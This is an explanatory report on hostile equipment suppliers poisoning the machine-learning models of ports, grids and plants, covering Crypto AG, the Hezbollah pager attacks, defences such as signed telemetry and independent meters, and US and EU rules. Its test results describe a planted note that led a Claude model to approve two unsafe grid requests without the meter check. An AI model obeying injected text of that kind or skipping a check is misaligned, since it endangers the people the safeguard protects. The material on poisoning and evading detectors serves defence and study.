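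Crypto AG also treated some customers differently from others. The committee believes that it never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the machines and influence their design. Another Swiss company, which the broadcaster SRF later identified as Omnisec, did sell them insecure equipment. According to a 2007 fact sheet the committee saw, many makers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for some customers at the urging of American and allied intelligence agencies. If that is right, Crypto AG was the most successful example of a fairly common practice.

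Most of the detail about Crypto AG comes from an internal CIA history and the recollections of retired BND officers, which journalists made public in 2020. Dover and Aldrich call these sources self-congratulatory, but note that the Germans wrote theirs partly to correct the American account, so agreement between the two is persuasive. The Swiss committee had no doubt that the CIA history was authentic, though it found mistakes about Switzerland.

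Half a century passed between the purchase and this full account, but parts of the secret came out much earlier. The journalist James Bamford described the arrangement in a book in the early 1980s, and Crypto AG dismissed his account as rumour. In 1986 President Reagan revealed that the United States had read Libyan messages, yet governments kept buying the machines. An operation on this scale can therefore stay partly secret for decades. A similar programme involving industrial sensors might also give rise to rumours and puzzle engineers long before anyone could prove it existed.

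Buyers trusted Crypto AG because Switzerland was neutral and they did not know who owned the company. China and the Soviet Union suspected its origins and bought nothing. A port that buys a crane from a Chinese state-owned company knows who owns the seller, so it at least has a reason to check the crane.

### Pagers that exploded

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded at nearly the same time. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots* puts the toll of the two attacks at about 30 dead, including two children, and 3,000 injured. Business Day's *Pager attacks on Hezbollah approved by Netanyahu* (2024) reports 39 dead and more than 3,400 wounded. In November the Israeli prime minister told his cabinet that he had approved the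 pager attack. DW's *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (2024) describes this as the first explicit Israeli claim of responsibility.

Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, described the operation to CBS News. They had an interest in making it sound clever, but the outline is plausible. Mossad began work on the walkie-talkies more than ten years before it used them, and hid explosives in their batteries. Hezbollah bought more than 16,000. Work on the pagers began in 2022, and by September 2024 Hezbollah members were carrying about 5,000 of them. Mossad made the pagers itself and used shell companies to trick Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, into a licensing deal and sell the pagers under its brand. Mossad also hired the saleswoman Hezbollah already dealt with, who did not know whom she was working for.

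Mossad expected the buyer to investigate, so it published fake advertisements and testimonials for the pager. In The Times of Israel's *You want to ensure that if they look, they find something*, a former spy said, "Not finding anything is not good." A customer that checked only the supplier's background would have found what looked like an ordinary company. When people outside Hezbollah tried to buy the pagers, Mossad quoted them a high price, so the rigged pagers reached only Hezbollah.

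Mossad's director gave the order after hints that Hezbollah was becoming suspicious. A hidden weapon loses its value once the target finds it, so its owner may use it early if the target becomes suspicious. It also works only once. One of the agents said, "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that."

Gold Apollo suffered some of the consequences. More than a dozen police officers and officials went to its founder's office to investigate, although he denied making the pagers and said they contained a chip that his company did not use (Michigan Public, 2024). Unlike Mossad's shell companies, a large crane maker has a reputation to lose. That makes it a more believable supplier, but a rival would lose more by sacrificing it.

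Both operations show that states will invest years in rigged products and wait for the right moment. They aren't evidence about any particular rival today, since the states involved were the United States, West Germany and Israel. They also didn't involve a model. The CIA wanted to read messages and Mossad wanted to injure people, and both aims are much more direct than causing a wrong prediction.

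### The case for poisoning

Hershkovitz and Scott Pleasants, a captain in the US Army Reserve, both explain why a state might want to poison a rival's models, and both emphasise that the state could deny it. In Pleasants's example, from *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), a model that inspects parts starts to pass defective ones, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes this from a software fault or ordinary drift.

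A supplier would have a harder time denying involvement than an anonymous hacker, because everyone knows whose sensor produced the reading. It could still claim that the fault was accidental. Britain's inspectors blamed the flaws in Huawei's equipment on poor engineering, probably correctly, and a supplier that had planted a flaw would hope inspectors reached the same conclusion.

Pleasants also argues that poisoning lasts, because a poisoned model might stay in use for months or years, whereas victims of ransomware know at once that something is wrong. Retraining on accurate readings might shorten that time, as retraining did with one of the language-model backdoors.

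Hershkovitz adds that poisoning doesn't require a break-in, because it works through the victim's ordinary data collection. If a supplier did it, the security team would have no intruder in the network to catch.

Hershkovitz also argues that a backdoor's trigger could be something that appears only in a conflict, such as a particular kind of radio interference. The operator couldn't see the backdoor, so it couldn't warn the rival off or punish it in advance. But the rival couldn't use the backdoor as a threat either, since a threat would prompt the operator to look for it. A hidden backdoor would therefore suit a state preparing for war better than one that wants concessions.

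Hiding another attack is the use of poisoning with the most experimental support. In the simulated chemical plant, poisoning kept a detector from raising an alarm until a shutdown was unavoidable, although that attacker knew the detector's design. A rival could also hide an attack without poisoning, by replaying old readings while the attack is under way, as Stuxnet did. Poisoning would be worth the trouble mainly where a detector would notice such a replay.

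Hershkovitz also warns that suspicion of poisoning can make leaders overrule their automated systems or abandon them. If so, a rival could do some damage without falsifying any readings.

### The case against

Pleasants's main example supports direct sabotage better than it supports data poisoning. In October 2022 Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, cut power in Ukraine while Russian missiles were striking Ukrainian cities. Pleasants describes how the unit spent months learning how the grid's control systems worked, and argues that poisoning an AI model works "identically". But Sandworm tripped circuit breakers through the grid's own management software and did not poison any model. After months of preparation, it chose a method that cut power at a known time.

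A supplier with access to equipment can likewise collect data, as makers of cranes and inverters already do, or it may be able to switch the equipment off, as Deye reportedly did with its inverters in 2024. It can see immediately whether either method worked. But a supplier that falsified readings might never learn whether they had any effect, because operators rarely show suppliers what their models predict.

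The supplier would also have to guess what happens to its readings. The false readings would have to survive cleaning, reach the training set, change the model and affect a decision. If each step independently had a 70% chance of succeeding, all four would succeed 24% of the time. In the water-system tests, the researchers removed most of this uncertainty by giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector.

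Selling the same sensor to many customers would improve the odds of some success. With 50 ports and a 24% chance at each, a supplier could expect to affect about 12 of them. But if each port also had a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and one discovery would lead every other customer to check its own sensors. These percentages are only illustrations, but any supplier that poisons widely faces the same problem. Pleasants counts scale as an advantage because corrupting one general-purpose model can affect every product built on it. A port's maintenance model is trained on that port's own cranes, so corrupting it would not affect other ports' models in that way.

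Even if a change succeeded, its effects would be hard for the rival to control. An attentive engineer may correct a demand forecast that always runs high. A detector that has learned to ignore a fault helps the rival only if that fault occurs. The error might also harm people the rival didn't mean to target, including its own shipping companies, which use the same ports.

A supplier could lose its market if it were discovered, though the evidence is mixed. After the Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler spent nine months in an Iranian prison, he publicly accused the company of selling rigged machines. By 1996 Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts. The BND had already sold its share to the CIA for $17 million because it feared exposure. Yet the company had survived a decade of published suspicions before that, and the CIA owned it until the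 late 2010s.

Dover and Aldrich give several reasons why customers stayed. Replacing the machines was expensive, and the alternatives might have been no safer, since American and German intelligence also worked to manipulate competing manufacturers or discredit their products. Some buyers worried more about their neighbours. Pakistan, for example, feared Indian codebreakers more than American ones. Ports that depend on one dominant crane maker might also find it hard to switch suppliers, even after a scandal.

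The United States acted against Huawei's equipment and foreign-made inverters without any public proof of sabotage. A supplier that expects governments to shut it out anyway has less to lose by cheating. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests despite having a great deal to lose, which suggests that companies don't always weigh the consequences of discovery carefully, or don't expect to be caught.

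The decision is harder for a state because the false readings would have to begin months or years before a crisis, while the supplier still had sales to protect, and would help only if the crisis came. Mossad accepted a ten-year wait for its walkie-talkies, but its shell companies had no other customers and the explosives did not depend on what the buyer did with its data. Once a crisis had begun, a state would care much less about future crane sales, but by then switching the cranes off would be quicker than poisoning a model.

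## How can an operator protect a model when it cannot trust its instruments?

Nobody has caught a supplier poisoning a customer's model, so an operator has to decide how much to spend guarding against an attack that may never happen. The defences differ mainly in their assumptions. Signing data helps only if the sensor measures correctly, and combining several sensors helps only if most of them do. Comparing readings with outside instruments requires just one instrument that the rival could not tamper with. Most defences at the training stage need some accurate data to start from.

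### What a signature proves

A digital signature is a code that a device calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from a holder of the secret key and has not changed since. Signatures make provenance, the record of where data came from and who could have changed it, much harder to forge. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA and five partners advise operators to log the path that data take and keep the data in a signed database that allows additions but no edits. The operator should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

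Signing works well against tampering with stored data. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a signing system the two built for telemetry from cloud services. Each program that produces data signs its records in batches, and each batch contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so removing or reordering a batch breaks the chain. A separate store keeps track of the latest batch, which exposes any deletion of the most recent records. The system detected every alteration in 500 trials in which He and Yu changed values, dropped records or cut off the end of the stored data. It also reported the resulting gaps in all 30 trials in which they interrupted the network. Reporting gaps matters because a missing record of a fault can look like normal running to a model.

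The protection also adds little data and takes little computing. It added 0.672 bytes to an average record of 18.4 bytes, or less than 4%, and one processor core could prepare and sign 3.76 million records a second. A small controller on a crane has far less computing power than the servers in this test, but it also produces far fewer readings.

A valid signature does not show that a reading is true. He and Yu assume that the producer's software and key are trustworthy, and they exclude compromised producers, stolen keys and data left out before signing. A sensor that reads 4 degrees too high would send false readings with valid signatures. *PECR* (2026), a proposal for using network telemetry to decide which security flaws to fix first, has the same limit. Even with authenticated sources, signed event numbers and independent corroboration, a compromised source that the operator treats as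 authoritative can submit plausible false observations.

Signatures prove even less if the manufacturer holds the key. A company that installs the key at the factory could keep a copy and sign readings that no sensor produced. The operator can avoid this by creating the key itself, but a manufacturer that supplies the software updates can still change readings before the sensor signs them. The operator's own computer can instead sign each reading as it arrives, but this proves only that nobody altered the reading afterwards. Declared origins can also be false. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents, points out that participants who want to look independent can hide or falsify where their information came from.

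Signing still helps against a dishonest supplier because it limits when the supplier can cheat. The supplier has to falsify a reading when it is measured and cannot later alter the historian to make the records match. If someone later proves that a sensor misreported, the signed record also shows which device sent which value and when. This evidence is weaker if several parties hold the key, since each could blame another.

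### How many false sensors can a plant tolerate?

Engineers often install several sensors for one quantity and trust the majority. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how far an operator can rely on this when an attacker controls some of the sensors. The operator knows the plant's equations, which are linear, and wants to recover its state, meaning the temperatures, levels and speeds that determine what the plant will do next. The attacker controls up to *q* of the plant's *p* sensors and can make them report anything, but cannot switch to different sensors while the readings are being recorded. The operator doesn't know which sensors the attacker controls.

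The operator can always recover the true state if and only if any two different states would give different readings in more than 2*q* sensors at some point in the record. Suppose a motor could be at 60 or 70 degrees, only four sensors would show the difference, and up to two sensors may be false (*q* = 2). If two read 60 and two read 70, either pair could be false, and the operator cannot tell which without a fifth sensor on the motor.

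A plant can therefore tolerate false readings from always fewer than half of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for almost all plants with *p* sensors, the maximum is *p*/2 − 1, rounded up. A plant with five sensors can tolerate two false ones, a plant with three or four can tolerate one, and a plant with two can tolerate none. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the usual summary, that recovery works when the attacker controls fewer than half of the measurements.

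That summary describes the best case, and the exact condition can be much stricter. Suppose a pumping station has five sensors, of which three measure the water and two measure the motor's temperature, and the temperature has no effect on the water. A difference in motor temperature would then show up in only two sensors. The condition requires more than 2*q*, so *q* must be zero, and a single false thermometer is enough to defeat the operator even if the other four sensors are accurate. The phrase "almost all plants" excludes those with parts that do not affect one another, but real plants often have such parts. The calculation also leaves out measurement noise, which would hide a very weak connection. The number of false sensors the operator can tolerate stops rising once the record has as many time steps as the plant has state variables, so waiting longer than that does not help.

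The worst case for a port is when one supplier made most of its sensors. Suppose five sensors measure the same motor, whose true temperature is 60 degrees, and the rival wants the port to believe it is 70.

| Who made the sensors | Readings | What the majority shows |
|---|---|---|
| Five suppliers, one of them the rival | 70, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60, correct |
| Five suppliers, two of them working together | 70, 70, 60, 60, 60 | 60, correct |
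| The rival made four, another company made one | 70, 70, 70, 70, 60 | 70, false |

In the last case the recovery method does harm. It looks for the smallest set of false sensors that could explain the readings, so it identifies the one accurate sensor as false, and the port's engineers might replace it. The method would also fail if the rival had made three of the five sensors. To stay within the limit, the port could buy at most two of the five from any one company.

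Sensors from several brands can depend on one party, so counting brands isn't enough. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), on detecting AI-generated images and video, recommends grouping signals that share a source or a weakness and not treating agreement within a group as independent confirmation. Following this advice, a port would group its sensors by who could have altered them. A thermometer from a neutral company belongs in ZPMC's group if ZPMC installed it, as many of the port contracts allowed. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* adds that even sensors with separate origins can share environmental noise, and that documents with separate origins can share an unrecorded source. The number of suppliers is therefore only an upper limit on the number of independent sources.

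Fawzi and colleagues also show that an operator can raise a plant's tolerance to the maximum by redesigning its local controller. This helps if an intruder is altering data on its way to the control room, because the local controller still receives accurate readings over a protected wire, but not if the sensor on that wire is false. Finding a plant's exact tolerance also takes a lot of computation, because it can mean testing every combination of sensors, of which there are 32 with five sensors and more than 10¹⁵ with fifty. Fawzi and colleagues offer a much faster way to recover the plant's state, but it may tolerate fewer false sensors.

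A rival that also made the pumps and valves could tamper with their operation as well as with the sensor readings. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the conditions for recovering the plant's state to that case, again given limits on how many sensors and actuators the attacker controls. According to the 2023 survey, recovering a plant's state does not by itself ensure that its equipment carries out commands correctly.

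Showkatbakhsh, Tabuada and Diggavi (2016) found in *Secure system identification* that an operator who does not know the plant's equations can still learn from data a model good enough to keep the plant stable, even with noisy readings and an attacker who knows everything. The operator needs an upper limit on the number of false sensors, and the remaining sensors have to reveal enough about the plant. Shinohara and colleagues' result is less encouraging. They proved that one freely altered sensor can make a plant's record look like an honest record from a different plant. The two results probably differ because Showkatbakhsh and colleagues ask only for a usable model and put a condition on the sensors. An operator that bought all its sensors from the rival cannot set a useful upper limit on how many are false.

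### Comparing readings with something else

An operator can use the laws of physics to check sensor readings without adding more sensors. Suppose a tank with a floor area of 20 square metres receives 10 cubic metres of water an hour and loses 8. The level should rise by 10 centimetres an hour. If the level sensor shows a rise of 5 centimetres, at least one instrument is wrong, although the operator can't tell which from this check alone.

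If the rival also made the two flow meters, it could set them to report 5 and 4 cubic metres an hour. The expected rise would then be 5 centimetres, matching the level sensor's reading, and all three instruments would be wrong by half. The operator could discover the error with a tape measure. Russo recommends combining knowledge of the plant with statistical tests that do not depend on it, because that knowledge may be biased. For example, the operator may have learned how a pump should perform from the supplier's manual.

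Operators can also compare different kinds of signal, such as a machine's error log and its temperature. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, warns that "correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong". They treat disagreement as a reason to seek further confirmation or give an automated system less freedom, but do not take agreement as proof. They list independent measurements among the main controls against manipulated telemetry.

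*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measures how much independent instruments help, using a simulated local electricity network with 26 solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage on nearby lines, so the network operator sometimes limits how much an installation may export. In each test, somebody asks the operator to relax a limit, and a safety check predicts whether the voltage would rise too far. The prediction depends partly on readings from the inverter makers' cloud services, which the attacker falsifies. The attacker cannot alter the network operator's own instruments or customers' electricity meters, so it resembles an inverter maker that supplied no other equipment.

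Without false readings, the check would have refused 99% of the unsafe requests in the attack tests. The table shows how several versions of the check performed when the solar readings were false. The last column shows the drawback of each version in ordinary use, measured in tests without an attack.

| Safety check | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and standard tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
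| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the same inverters again | 94% | 3% |
| Checking whether four independent meters fit the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculating the voltage from the four meters | 3% | 21% |

The standard tests failed because the network had few other instruments near the solar panels, so little contradicted the false readings. Requesting the readings again returned the same false values. Checking the estimate against the independent meters helped only partly, because a well-placed false reading could stay within the meters' error. The operator got most of the benefit only when it discarded the suspect voltage and started from the meter readings.

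The check refused a fifth of safe requests, which is a lot, but Xia deliberately chose requests close to the limit. It refused 56% of safe requests that would have brought the voltage within 0.25% of the limit, and only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Cutting the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered refusals from 36% to 9%.

Many operators would instead feed the extra readings into the calculation that estimates the state of the whole network. Xia compared the two approaches after setting both to refuse roughly the same share of safe requests. The combined estimate let through about 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the separate recalculation. Because the combined estimate also used many false readings, the four accurate ones moved it only about a sixth of the way back to the truth. Giving all the solar readings much less weight cut the share of unsafe requests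 let through to about 10%, but the operator then has to decide in advance which source to distrust.

Xia also tailored attacks to the check that used independent meters. An early version of the check let through 87% of unsafe requests because it still took one input from the solar readings. After Xia replaced that input with the operator's own commands, the tailored attack got 20% through. The meters' labels also depended on the operator's records. When those records placed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three circuits, the meters were mislabeled the same way, and the best check still approved 12% of unsafe requests.

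In a further test, three Claude models decided whether to approve requests and could choose whether to read the meters first. They read them in 89% to 100% of cases, and false readings alone never led them to approve a dangerous request. But after an attacker planted a note saying that no verification was necessary, one model approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. A compulsory check outside the model prevented every violation that the note otherwise caused. Operators should therefore not let AI agents decide when to check.

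These tests concern decisions, not training, but an operator could make the same comparison before adding readings to a training set. A port could buy a few thermometers from another company and attach them to crane motors at random times, rather than permanently duplicating every sensor. If a crane's sensor is wrong 5% of the time, 20 random checks have a 64% chance of coinciding with at least one false reading, and 60 checks have a 95% chance. For the checks to work, the error has to be larger than the normal disagreement between two thermometers and, as the Volkswagen case suggests, the supplier must not know when the checks happen.

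### Protecting the training

Robust learning methods, such as Antidote and the regression for electricity demand, need most of the data to be accurate. Kim, Fang and Lavaei (2025) proved in *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks* that one such method can learn how a complicated plant responds to its inputs, provided that the chance of an attack at any moment stays below a threshold. An attacker who acts all the time, using everything that has happened so far, creates what they call "a new normal", and the operator can no longer identify the true system. Their guarantee covers a sensor that misreports only during rare events, but not one that a manufacturer adjusts every day.

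NSA recommends combining several models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Losada and colleagues tested this idea on photographs without sorting their data by source. A port could instead train one model on the data from each supplier's equipment, giving each supplier one vote. This works only if every supplier's equipment provides enough data, and nobody appears to have tested it on industrial readings.

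NSA also advises operators to filter suspicious values out of the data before every training run, but gives no figures for how well this works. The tests on the simulated internet backbone suggest that filtering does little against gradual poisoning.

Two other pieces of NSA's advice look weak against a supplier. NSA suggests adding accurate data until it outnumbers the poison. It limits this to cases with few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text gave little protection even then, and a port whose only motor sensors come from the rival has no accurate data to add. NSA also considers gradual change more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. That is reasonable for most operators, since drift is common and poisoning is rare. But a patient attacker's poisoning would look like drift, and an operator that responded by retraining would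 train its model on the false readings.

A frozen copy of an older model can reveal slow changes. Suppose the operator retrains the motor detector, which initially accepts readings from 57 to 63 degrees, every month on the previous month's readings. If the sensor's readings rise by a quarter of a degree a month while the true temperature stays at 60, the retrained detector adjusts to the drift and raises hardly any extra alarms. A copy frozen at the start would raise about eight times as many alarms as usual after four months, and half of all readings would set it off after a year.

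The operator would then know that something had changed, but would need another thermometer to tell whether the motor was running hotter or the sensor was reading wrong. In a plant that changes a lot, the frozen copy would also raise constant false alarms, as in the water plant where drift made an old detector useless. It would not detect a sensor that had been wrong by the same amount since installation.

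An operator can avoid some of these problems by testing the model on data from another source. For a maintenance predictor, the best source may be what mechanics find when they open a gearbox, since their findings don't depend on the sensor. But failures are rare, so a single year's results could easily mislead. Suppose an accurate predictor misses 10% of failures and a poisoned one misses 30%. In a year with ten failures, the accurate predictor would miss three or more about 7% of the time, and the poisoned one would miss no more than one about 15% of the time. A port could pool results with others that use the same cranes, but pooled results would not reveal a sensor that the supplier had altered for one customer.

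An operator that finds false readings needs older data and models to return to. In the earlier example of a detector that retrains on the past year's readings, an attacker needed at least 20 months to shift it far. An operator that deleted everything older than a year would by then have no accurate readings left. NSA accepts that operators may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant, but the oldest readings could be the most valuable against this kind of attack.

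The readings and their signatures take up little storage. A hundred sensors that report every second produce about 3.2 billion readings a year. At He and Yu's average record size, that comes to about 58 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and the signatures would add about 2 more. The larger problem with going back to an old model is that it may no longer suit the plant, so it is usually better to remove the affected readings and train again. To do that, the operator has to know when the false readings began, and the frozen copy's alarms could give a rough date.

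### What the official guidance assumes

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the NSA guidance on 22 May 2025 and encouraged operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it. The guidance covers supply-chain risks from datasets that third parties compile and from material on the web, but not from a company that built the operator's own instruments. NSA advises using data from authoritative sources wherever possible, but the authoritative source for the temperature of a crane's motor is normally the crane's own sensors.

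NSA also suggests requiring data suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A dishonest supplier would sign such a certificate, though a false one might help the operator in court. The guidance's closest example to an equipment problem is in its section on drift, where a data source switches from miles to kilometres and no one adjusts the model for the change. A supplier could deliberately cause the same kind of error through a software update.

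On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published their principles for AI in industrial systems. These come much closer to the case of a hostile manufacturer because they warn about foreign suppliers and access to operational data. CISA also recommends teaching staff to check a model's output against alternative sensors, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. It doesn't specify in that recommendation that the alternative sensor should come from another company.

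CISA advises an operator that buys a ready-made AI system to choose one that the supplier of its industrial equipment agrees with. This makes sense when the supplier is honest, because an incompatible system could disrupt the plant. But asking for agreement tells the supplier which model the operator plans to use, which could help a hostile supplier poison it. In the water-system experiments, poisoning worked in large part because the attacker knew about the detector. An operator that doubts its supplier could instead ask which data formats and connections the equipment supports, then test compatibility itself without naming the model.

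## What do governments require of operators and suppliers?

NSA and CISA's advice on data security is not binding. The binding rules in the United States mostly control who may sell new equipment, and the officials behind them write about spying and shutdowns far more than about false readings. The European Union's AI Act names data poisoning, but its wording fits attacks by outsiders better than attacks by suppliers, and the relevant duties will apply later than planned.

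### Inverters and robots in the United States

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made inverters and advanced robots to the list of security risks that already included Huawei and ZTE. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import, market or sell them, and new models on the list cannot get it. The FCC (2026) explains in its fact sheet that it cannot add equipment by itself and must act on the findings of national security agencies. Here the findings came from a group of agencies that the White House convened.

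The FCC (2026) narrowed the entry on inverters on 20 August. The entry now covers only inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and contain, or can accept, a component for remote communication, control, sensing, data collection or monitoring, whether the connection is wired or wireless. The Department of War had concluded that an inverter that can't connect to the grid generally threatens only its own site.

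An inverter does not count as foreign if it qualifies for a US tax credit for domestic manufacturing, or if it is made in a US factory and American components make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. *It Happened* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives, notes that the list therefore covers an American brand built abroad but may not cover an inverter that a foreign-owned company builds in the United States.

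The content test is based on cost, which is a poor guide to who controls an inverter's readings. The part that measures voltage may be a small share of the price, so an inverter made in the United States could pass with measuring circuits and software from a rival. The tax credit is stricter because it excludes inverters made with "material assistance" from a prohibited foreign entity, a legal category that includes companies the Chinese government controls.

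The robots on the list are mobile ones, such as humanoids and four-legged machines. The definition quoted in Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* covers devices that move along the ground at a distance from their operator, in response to commands or sensor data, so it seems to exclude a robot arm bolted to a factory floor. The list does not name port cranes, which the US government regulates in other ways.

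The listing does not affect equipment that owners have already bought, and companies may still import and sell models that the FCC authorised earlier. Federal agencies may still buy listed products. *Foreign Inverter Ban* (Martin, 2026) reports the FCC's answer that existing authorisations do not expire.

Manufacturers may also keep updating the software in those older models. The FCC's rules would otherwise have prohibited this, because an older model becomes listed equipment as soon as its type goes on the list. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifts that prohibition until at least 1 January 2029 for updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", such as security patches, but hardware changes remain forbidden.

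The waiver makes sense as a defence against intruders, who exploit unpatched flaws. But it also preserves the access that matters most for sensor data, because the manufacturer can keep revising an inverter's software, and with it the readings the inverter reports, for at least two more years. Minor updates generally need no filing with the FCC. Falsifying readings would not fit the waiver's purpose, but the FCC's procedures are not designed to check whether readings are true. The ban on hardware changes helps a little, because a manufacturer cannot lawfully redesign the sensors in an older model and keep selling it under the same authorisation.

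A manufacturer that wants to sell a new foreign-made inverter can apply to the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for conditional approval. According to Stoel Rives, the manufacturer must disclose every owner with a stake of 5% or more, the origin of each component and of the software, and who owns the software updates. It must also commit to a plan for manufacturing in the United States and report its progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

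Stoel Rives found that this process includes no code audit and gives manufacturers no way to show that outsiders cannot manipulate their devices. The disclosures would help an operator group its sensors by who could have altered them, but manufacturers submit them to the government, not to their customers.

The reasons the FCC quoted in July for listing inverters were shutdown, spying and data theft. Martin quotes another part of the agencies' finding, that manufacturers, particularly Chinese ones, may be able to push extra power onto the grid, damaging equipment and possibly causing an outage. The finding on robots does mention manipulated data, but the example in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Imports of Foreign Made Power Inverters, Autonomous Robots Banned by FCC* is about spying, in which someone gained remote access to thousands of robot vacuum cleaners, including their cameras, microphones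 and maps of people's homes. The reasons the FCC quoted do not mention models that learn from a device's data.

### Cranes and cars

In 2024 the US Coast Guard issued two security directives, 105-4 and 105-5, on Chinese-made ship-to-shore cranes. They require the cranes' owners and operators to take steps to manage cyber risks, but the Coast Guard treats the steps as sensitive and does not publish them. Its public notice of the second directive cites how common the cranes are, intelligence about China's interest in disrupting American infrastructure, and the remote access built into the cranes. These reasons all concern disruption, though the unpublished steps could include checks on the cranes' readings.

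A broader Coast Guard rule took effect in July 2025 and gives regulated ports until July 2027 to submit cybersecurity plans. It also requires them to monitor and document remote connections by outside companies. Those records could show that a crane maker's technician logged in just before the temperature readings shifted, but not necessarily what the technician did.

A tariff may lead a port to buy its cranes elsewhere, but a port that pays it gets the same crane with the same sensors. The United States has charged a 25% duty on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes since September 2024. It planned a further 100% duty from November 2025, but suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Whether a port that orders a crane today must pay the higher duty depends on whether the government renewed that suspension.

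In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned the sale of new passenger vehicles with certain Chinese or Russian communication and self-driving software, starting with model year 2027. The ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The department's stated concerns were that adversaries could collect sensitive data or manipulate cars remotely, rather than that sensors could supply false readings. The rule's definition of communication systems excludes parts used only for sensing, such as lidar, radar and cameras. A carmaker may therefore train a driving model on readings from a Chinese sensor, provided that the restricted software comes from elsewhere.

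The car rule is stricter than the inverter waiver about later changes. It exempts older Chinese software only if no Chinese-controlled company has maintained or altered it since 17 March 2026, while the inverter waiver allows the original manufacturer to keep making changes.

### The European Union

The EU has used its own spending to discourage the purchase of Chinese inverters. Xu (2026), in *US ban on Chinese inverters would harm local power industry, firms warn*, reports that earlier in 2026 the EU banned inverters from "high-risk" suppliers in all EU-funded projects. Solar farms built without EU money can still use them.

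In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a much wider power in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. It would allow the EU to identify high-risk suppliers and restrict their equipment in critical sectors, including mobile networks. The revision can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, both adopt it.

The AI Act covers the models themselves in much more detail. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs or performance. The provider must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. The Act lists model poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err as separate attacks, a distinction that reports about telemetry often miss.

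Many models that learn from equipment may fall outside the clause. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not mention ports, and a model that predicts when a crane's gearbox will fail probably isn't a safety component. The Act's preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A water company's detector might therefore fall outside the clause if its only job is to find intruders, though researchers have poisoned that kind of model most often.

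It is also uncertain how the phrase "unauthorised third parties" applies to a supplier. A crane or inverter maker usually has the customer's permission to access the equipment but not to falsify readings, so a court might well treat it as unauthorised if it falsified them. But a company preparing for an audit could easily take the phrase to mean only hackers, and leave its suppliers' sensors unchecked.

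These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already in service on the starting date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Ordinary retraining might not count as such a change, so a model could keep learning from doubtful sensors for years without having to meet the poisoning requirement.

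The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers of connected products to protect the integrity of data, commands and software against changes "not authorised by the user". This wording fits a dishonest supplier better than the AI Act's wording because the customer decides what is authorised. A regulator would still have to discover that the readings were false, and the law does not require manufacturers to prove that a sensor measures accurately.

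The table compares the dangers that officials or the laws name publicly.

| Rule | Dangers named | False data? | Training of models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US listing of inverters | Shutdown, excess power, spying, data theft | No | No |
| US listing of robots | Spying, remote takeover, manipulated data | Yes, briefly | No |
| US directives on cranes | Remote control, disruption of ports | No | No |
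| US limits on car parts | Data theft, remote manipulation of cars | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Poisoned training data, deceptive inputs | Yes | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Unauthorised changes to data and software | Yes | No |

American officials may have considered false readings and judged them less urgent than shutdown and spying, which are simpler for an adversary. A rule that keeps a supplier's new equipment off the grid reduces all three risks. The omission of false readings from the published reasons matters more once the equipment is installed. An operator that responded only to those reasons would isolate its inverters from the internet and arrange backup power, but might still train its forecasting model on whatever the inverters reported.

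### Objections to the bans

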